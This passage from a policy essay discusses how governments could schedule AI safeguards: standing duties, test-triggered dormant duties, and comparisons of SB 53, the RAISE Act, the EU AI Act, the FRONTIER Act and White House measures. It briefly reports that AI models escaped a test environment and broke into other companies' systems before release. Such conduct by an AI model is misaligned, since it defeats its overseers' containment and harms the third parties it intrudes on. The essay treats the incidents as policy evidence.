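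Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences further along the path to harm, especially around the specific inputs needed to turn a capability into an attack, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. This favours specific safeguards over the general ones usually preferred, because a check on DNA orders would still work when anyone could download the model. Such a check also fits Sytsma's advice to choose enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of possible attackers rises, since a DNA supplier's costs depend mainly on its orders and customers, not on how many people have a capable model.

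Scarce inputs can become cheap too. Building the first synthetic poliovirus genome in 2002 cost $300,000, and IFP puts the price of the same material today at under $1,000. Benchtop machines that print DNA could let some buyers avoid suppliers, and IFP says nobody works full-time on securing them. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time for vaccines and other defences, much the same role Sytsma gives to export controls.

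Sytsma's argument is weakest for cyberattacks. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a software flaw to exploit, and doesn't have to go through a specialist supplier. Running many AI agents at once takes a lot of computing power, but legitimate customers use the same chips. The flaw is often the scarcest input. Defenders can make flaws rarer, but they have to do so across hundreds of thousands of organisations, and programmers keep writing new ones.

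Controls on models matter more against hacking than against biological weapons, because for biological weapons suppliers offer a second line of defence. Delaying attackers also helps more in cybersecurity, because software fixes last. Neither model controls nor supplier controls deal with a developer's own model going wrong, because then nobody has to acquire anything.

### When to buy early

A hazard-specific safeguard is worth buying before the hazard appears if the harm would be severe, the safeguard takes longer to build than the likely warning time, no general safeguard would do the same job, and the specific one has enough value outside AI to cover much of its cost. Biological attacks and large cyberattacks would both cause severe harm, but the safeguards against them differ on the other three conditions.

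| Measure | Lead time | Could a general safeguard replace it? | Value if AI adds nothing to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Years, mostly to pass laws | No | Moderate; it hinders accidents and attackers without AI |
| Pathogen early warning | Two to three years | No | High; it detects natural outbreaks |
| Respirators and ready factories | Long, especially for medicines | No | High in any airborne pandemic |
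| Training-data filtering | Must start before training | Partly for a closed model; hardly at all for an open one | Almost none |
| Large-scale software repair | Several years | Partly; restricting access buys time | High; it stops ordinary criminals |

A safeguard can be worth buying without any forecast about AI if it has enough value outside AI. Early warning is the clearest case, because natural outbreaks alone could justify its cost. Respirators and software repair are also good early purchases, although neither has a reliable price at the scale a government would need. The case for DNA screening depends more on estimates of rare events, but its expected return is high enough to justify buying it even if those estimates contain large errors.

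The only reason to filter training data is the chance that AI will help someone make a weapon. A developer that keeps its weights secret can rely partly on classifiers and add stronger ones after a warning. A developer that plans to publish its weights won't have that option, so it has much more reason to filter early.

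## Which duties regulators could impose before dangerous capabilities appear

Companies will buy some of the best early safeguards only if a government requires them, because most of the benefit goes to others. The regulator then faces the same problem as a buyer, but for a whole industry. Requiring every safeguard now could waste a lot of money, but waiting for proof of each danger would leave too little time to put the slowest safeguards in place.

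### A schedule in two parts

A law can deal with this by having duties take effect at different points. Standing duties apply once a developer passes a certain size, level of spending or amount of training compute (the computing power used to train a model). They suit general safeguards, which a regulator can justify without knowing what the next model will be able to do. Dormant duties are written into the same law but apply only after a test result triggers them. They suit safeguards against specific hazards.

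| Duty | Hazards it serves | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security against criminals and insiders | All that depend on a stolen model | Size, spending or compute |
| Logs, account bans and an incident team | Nearly all | Size, spending or compute |
| Regular tests for dangerous abilities | All that testers know how to measure | Size, spending or compute |
| A written plan for each dormant duty | All on the regulator's list | Size, spending or compute |
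| Biology filter and vetted access for biologists | Biological weapons | Tests cannot rule out serious help to a novice |
| Cyber filter and early access for defenders | Cyberattacks | The model finds or exploits flaws that freely available models cannot |
| Weight security against leading states | Mainly theft of a model that speeds up AI research | The model can do much of a researcher's job |

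A duty can stay dormant only if the developer can finish the safeguard within the warning time. For a slower safeguard, the regulator can make the early steps a standing duty, pay for them itself, or accept that the protection will be late.

Tests also often give unclear results. If a dormant duty starts only when testers prove that a model is dangerous, a developer gains by testing badly. It would be better to start the duty when testers cannot rule out the danger, the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Some duties will then start for models that turn out to be harmless, so the law also needs a way to end them, for instance when better tests rule out the danger or an equally capable model is free to download.

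Two safeguards don't fit this division. DNA-order screening guards against only one hazard, but it has enough value outside AI to be a standing duty, and that duty falls on DNA suppliers. Training-data filtering has to happen before there is a model to test, so a test result would come too late to trigger it. The regulator could at least require a developer that plans to publish its model's weights to put its decision on data filtering in writing before training begins.

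### One developer, from fundraising to release

Halden, an invented company, has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years, or $400 million a year. All the costs below are also invented.

Halden's standing duties begin fourteen months before its next release, when its spending passes the regulator's threshold of $1 billion over three years. The duties cost $12 million a year, or 3% of what Halden spends on AI: $5 million for weight security, $3 million for an incident team, $2 million for logs and monitoring software, and $2 million for tests and an outside audit.

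Ten months before release, just before training starts, Halden files a plan that lists the tests it will run and how long each dormant safeguard would take to build. Halden intends to keep the model's weights secret, so it may leave biology papers in the training data and rely on a filter later.

Six months before release, engineers test a half-trained version of the model. The schedule sets two thresholds for each hazard, a lower one for preparing and an upper one for acting. The model passes the lower threshold for hacking, and the biology results are too unclear to rule out that it passes the lower threshold there too. Halden therefore spends $2 million drafting rules for both filters and finding specialists to review cases.

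Training ends three months before the planned release. The finished model scores above the upper mark for hacking, and testers still cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a weapon. Both duties take effect, and Halden pays another $14 million for the two filters and for vetting customers. Three months is enough time to comply because the rules and the shared software already exist. The model scores far below both marks for automated research, so the duty to keep out foreign states does not take effect.

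Halden has spent $30 million by the release date: $14 million on 14 months of standing duties, $2 million on preparation and $14 million on the filters. It would have spent only the first $14 million if every test had come back clean. A law that made the filters a standing duty would have required the full $30 million whatever the tests showed. If the law had imposed no standing duties, Halden would have reached the final tests without logs, an incident team or draft rules, and would have had to choose between a long delay and a release without protection.

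This calculation depends on the half-time test. If the dangerous ability appeared only at the end of training, Halden would have three months to do everything, and the release would probably be delayed. A regulator can't remove that risk, but it can require the delay by law, so that Halden isn't put at a disadvantage for waiting while a competitor releases its product.

### What the existing rules require

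California acted first in the United States with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, protect their weights and manage the models they use in-house. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office.

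New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also gave its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

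Both laws have a large gap, since neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, as Fist and colleagues observe. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so this incident, the clearest warning of 2026, was not reportable there.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

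Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a safety framework and then a report on how each model meets it. Winter and Bullock note that signatories must provide considerably more information than the American state laws require, and that some of it goes to the regulator, the European AI Office, and not to the public.

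The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, comes close to the two-part schedule. It would place developers in three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a published framework and a yearly outside audit. Companies in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation that could see unredacted records at any time.

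The bill also has a triggered part, under which a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also close California's gap by requiring reports of any loss of control or theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill as pending after its referral to two House committees on July 23.

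The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over worries that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials run classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*,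 2026).

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that the two-page text says each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up the team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

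The table compares the six duties. Lead time means the time from adoption to the date the duties apply, excluding drafting and debate. The cost ratings are rough judgements based on what each rule requires.

| Rule | Hazards served | Cost if no hazard appears | Lead time | Standing or triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control | Low; mainly documents and staff time | Three months | Standing; companies choose their own thresholds |
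| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Low | About a year | Standing; companies choose their own thresholds |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | The same, plus harmful manipulation | Moderate; tests, security and reports for each model | One year to the duties, two to enforcement | Standing; companies define the risk levels that call for more |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control | Moderate; higher in the top tier | Up to a year for existing large developers | Mostly standing; emergency orders are triggered |
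| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Cyberattacks | Low; the wait of up to 30 days applies only above the threshold | Two months | Triggered by classified tests |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; models that break into systems | Low to moderate; a team, an auditor and a board committee | Three to four months | Standing |

Almost all legally binding rules are standing duties, and most concern information. Under only one rule does a government set a capability threshold in advance, and that rule is voluntary and covers only hacking. Developers also can't design safeguards around a threshold they learn about only after officials have tested the finished model, and the June order keeps the testing process classified.

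Whether a law covers Halden depends on the law's trigger. Suppose Halden's revenue was $200 million over the three years. California and New York would not count it as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act would cover it because of how much it spends. But if Halden used a more efficient method to train an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, none of the three American laws would cover that model. Only the EU's law would, because its threshold is lower.

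### When companies write their own triggers

California and New York let each company decide which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them. Their laws require each company to have a policy and follow it. This was a sensible start because the companies knew the most about their models, but it lets a company reduce its duties by rewriting its policy.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were strict if-then commitments. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or hold back the release. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused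 alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

The new version added two regular publications. Risk reports, due every three to six months, describe what the company's models can do and how well its safeguards work. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse and public policy. The goals include research into far stronger information security, automated attacks that find more weaknesses than human bug hunters do, and central records of the company's AI development that can be searched for signs of insider threats.

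The roadmap resembles a set of standing duties in its timing, because work on slow, general safeguards starts without waiting for a test result. This fixes a weakness of the old policy. Anthropic had also found that it probably couldn't reach the highest security levels alone.

Anthropic's roadmap does not bind the company the way a duty would. Anthropic calls the items public goals, grades its own progress and can change them. California's law requires a developer to follow its published framework, but Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for that purpose, so the state probably couldn't fine it for missing a roadmap goal. A regulator could change this with little added burden by requiring every large developer to publish such a roadmap, have an outsider grade it and explain any goal it drops. The FRONTIER Act already includes a version of the last requirement, which would give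 a developer 30 days to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework.

Government-written triggers can depend on measurements that do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for this. Testers have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, self-improving AI or even CBRN ability, and the framework left CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to develop methods later with the firms it would measure. The institute cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

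This is a strong argument against relying on dormant duties alone, but a weaker one against writing them early, because agreeing on a test also takes time. A regulator could begin with hacking, where a model's success is fairly easy to check, and use "cannot rule it out" as the trigger for biology until better tests exist. Test-based triggers may be least reliable for loss of control, so more of the protection against it has to be in force from the start.

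### Three proposals

Winter and Bullock propose radical optionality, a strategy of building the state's capacity now and restricting later. Their proposed measures include public transparency rules, confidential reports to government, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, security standards and better pay for experts. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have meant about five companies each emailing the Commerce Department every few months.

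California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk. Other employees, such as an engineer who discovers a problem, must rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal acts. Winter and Bullock point out that publicly releasing a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, without warning, would probably not have broken any law. They support a bill that would protect anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger.

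Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, are mainly concerned with models that automate AI research. They are unsure that governments should ever slow AI development down, and want preparations that would make sense even if the answer is no. An intervention has to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
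3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third is the low-regret test. The fourth and fifth address a risk that a cost estimate would miss, which is that a measure can cost society little and still let the least careful company take over the market.

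Their 23 recommendations fall into seven areas, from transparency to diplomacy. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the centre would write guidelines on when automated research becomes too risky and what should happen then. A consortium would develop ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are being used, a field with barely 50 people. The government would also build a small, highly secure data centre. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. Because such a facility is slow to build, the government would pay for it once and every developer could use it in an emergency.

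Some of the 23 recommendations meet the five criteria better than others. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines would cost American and allied firms sales every year, whether or not automated research ever became dangerous. Fist and colleagues count a longer American lead over China as a benefit in itself. Readers who doubt that would have to treat the export controls as a bet that automated research will become dangerous.

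The third proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025), argues that the law should regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than individual models or uses. A compute threshold has become a poor guide to a model's abilities, partly because newer models gain a lot from computing power used while they answer. Many dangers also come from how a company behaves, such as how it guards its secrets, supervises its staff and uses unreleased models in-house. A trigger based on a company's spending on AI research would cover this conduct and exempt small firms.

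The case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach became stronger in 2026, when models broke into outside systems before their release. A rule that starts at deployment would have taken effect too late. Their approach suits standing duties very well, but it can't determine when dormant duties should apply. A spending threshold doesn't show whether a model can help make a virus, so a regulator still has to test the model before it knows which filter to require.

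All three proposals include building government expertise, but they differ on who should receive information. Winter and Bullock want companies to give detailed reports confidentially to an agency, and to tell the public only what they can disclose without harming their business. Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure, because outside researchers could use the information, but they would legally require it only for risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They would rely on persuading companies to share information about the science of AI progress. This leaves a gap in the area most important to their argument, because a company whose research was suddenly speeding up would have the strongest commercial reason to withhold that information.

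The two proposals also differ on how much to settle in the statute. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which developers the law covers and update the definition often. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger is simple enough for lawmakers to write into the statute itself. The two approaches are compatible if the statute names the kind of trigger and an agency adjusts the threshold. In a later summary, Bullock (2026) says that radical optionality is also compatible with private regulators, liability rules and laws that let companies choose their own precautions.

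### Small firms and outdated thresholds

Fixed costs are hardest on the smallest companies. Halden's $12 million a year is 3% of its AI spending, but the same duties would take 30% of a start-up's $40 million budget. Large companies might welcome such rules as a barrier to new rivals. A size threshold solves most of this problem, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers work better than a single cutoff because the burden grows in steps.

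The threshold creates a different problem, because a small developer can build a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. Standing duties would miss a company like that, but dormant duties could still cover it if the government offers free tests and the trigger applies to any developer's model. A start-up whose model triggered those duties would still lack the shared software and staff that make a filter quick to add, so it would probably have to delay its release or sell the model through a larger company that has them.

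Early rules can also lock in the wrong standard. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, but personal computers soon made most of the act irrelevant. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock believe DeepSeek's cheap model would have made that figure more or less obsolete within months. They also criticize the EU for making the model the thing its law regulates. Nobody can say for certain when a modified model becomes a new one that triggers separate duties.

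Their remedy is to let agencies update the definitions, but companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the cyber-reporting law shows how long an agency can take to supply the details. A reasonable compromise is for the statute to set an initial number that applies immediately and for an agency to revise it on a fixed timetable.

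The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years, but would only let it raise them. That protects small firms as computing gets cheaper. However, if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, the thresholds would need to fall, or the law would cover fewer and fewer of the models it was written for. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, so California could not fill the gap. Changing a few words in the bill would let the department lower the thresholds as well.

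### Powers that someone could misuse

Information duties are hard to abuse, but a government could more easily abuse the power to stop a model, as the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June suggested. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute in which they believe the Department of War misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that a government would want the same powers in a real emergency.

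Their other reply is that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. That helps against an overzealous official but does little if the White House itself misuses the power. A reader commenting under Bullock's summary raised a related worry that the Supreme Court made it harder to build a stable, expert regulator when it ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence in June 2026.

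The FRONTIER Act would place procedural limits on the power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

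These limits are much better than none, but they might not have prevented the June withdrawal, because the government used export controls and could argue that an export order rests on other grounds. Also, 45 days is a long time for hospitals or banks that depend on a model. A government that adopts the two-part schedule can leave out emergency powers at first, since neither the standing nor the dormant duties need them. But if a crisis came before the next bill, the government would have to rely on a developer's cooperation or on older laws not written for AI.

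### When cheap duties crowd out needed ones

A government that has passed an easy law may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and the Accord carries the same danger. It creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves room for lawmakers to turn the measures into law later, but sets no date or condition. A company could hire an auditor by December 31, give the auditor little to do, and announce that it had kept its promise.

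Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support the light ones anyway, because a ban on developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. That is a fair description of what legislatures will pass, but it doesn't show that passing the light rules would leave the chances of stricter ones unchanged. As Britain's pandemic strategy showed, an impressive document can make officials less worried than they should be.

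The two-part schedule offers some protection because lawmakers vote on the demanding duties at the same time as the easy ones. When a model crosses a threshold, nobody has to pass a new law while arguing about that model. The protection is weaker if lawmakers leave an agency to define the triggers later and it never does. A law could guard against this by setting a default. If the agency hasn't set a threshold for a listed hazard within two years, the duty would start whenever the developer's own tests fail to rule out serious harm.

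### Waiting for evidence

The most common argument against acting now is that policy should follow evidence, and the evidence of catastrophic harm from AI is still thin. People who make this argument can cite nuclear power as an example of how a mistaken rule can do damage for decades. Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use.

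In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy but object to setting a high bar of proof before any regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about risks and choose what to study and publish. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented danger leaves no record until it happens. They compare the demand for more proof with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which funded doubt for decades and so delayed rules that the evidence already supported.

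The comparison with tobacco is fair about incentives but proves less than it may seem to. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer long before governments acted, whereas the laboratory trials of AI and biology really are inconclusive. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a stronger case with their practical proposal, a list of 15 things a government could require that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting independent assessors test systems. Someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated should want most of these too, because the results might support that view.

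That reasoning covers the information duties on the standing list, but not weight security or an incident team, which reveal little about whether a hazard exists. A regulator has to justify those by weighing their cost against their other benefits. Security against criminals is easy to justify this way, but the sceptics are right to ask for more evidence before the government orders every large developer to build a data centre that can keep out foreign states.
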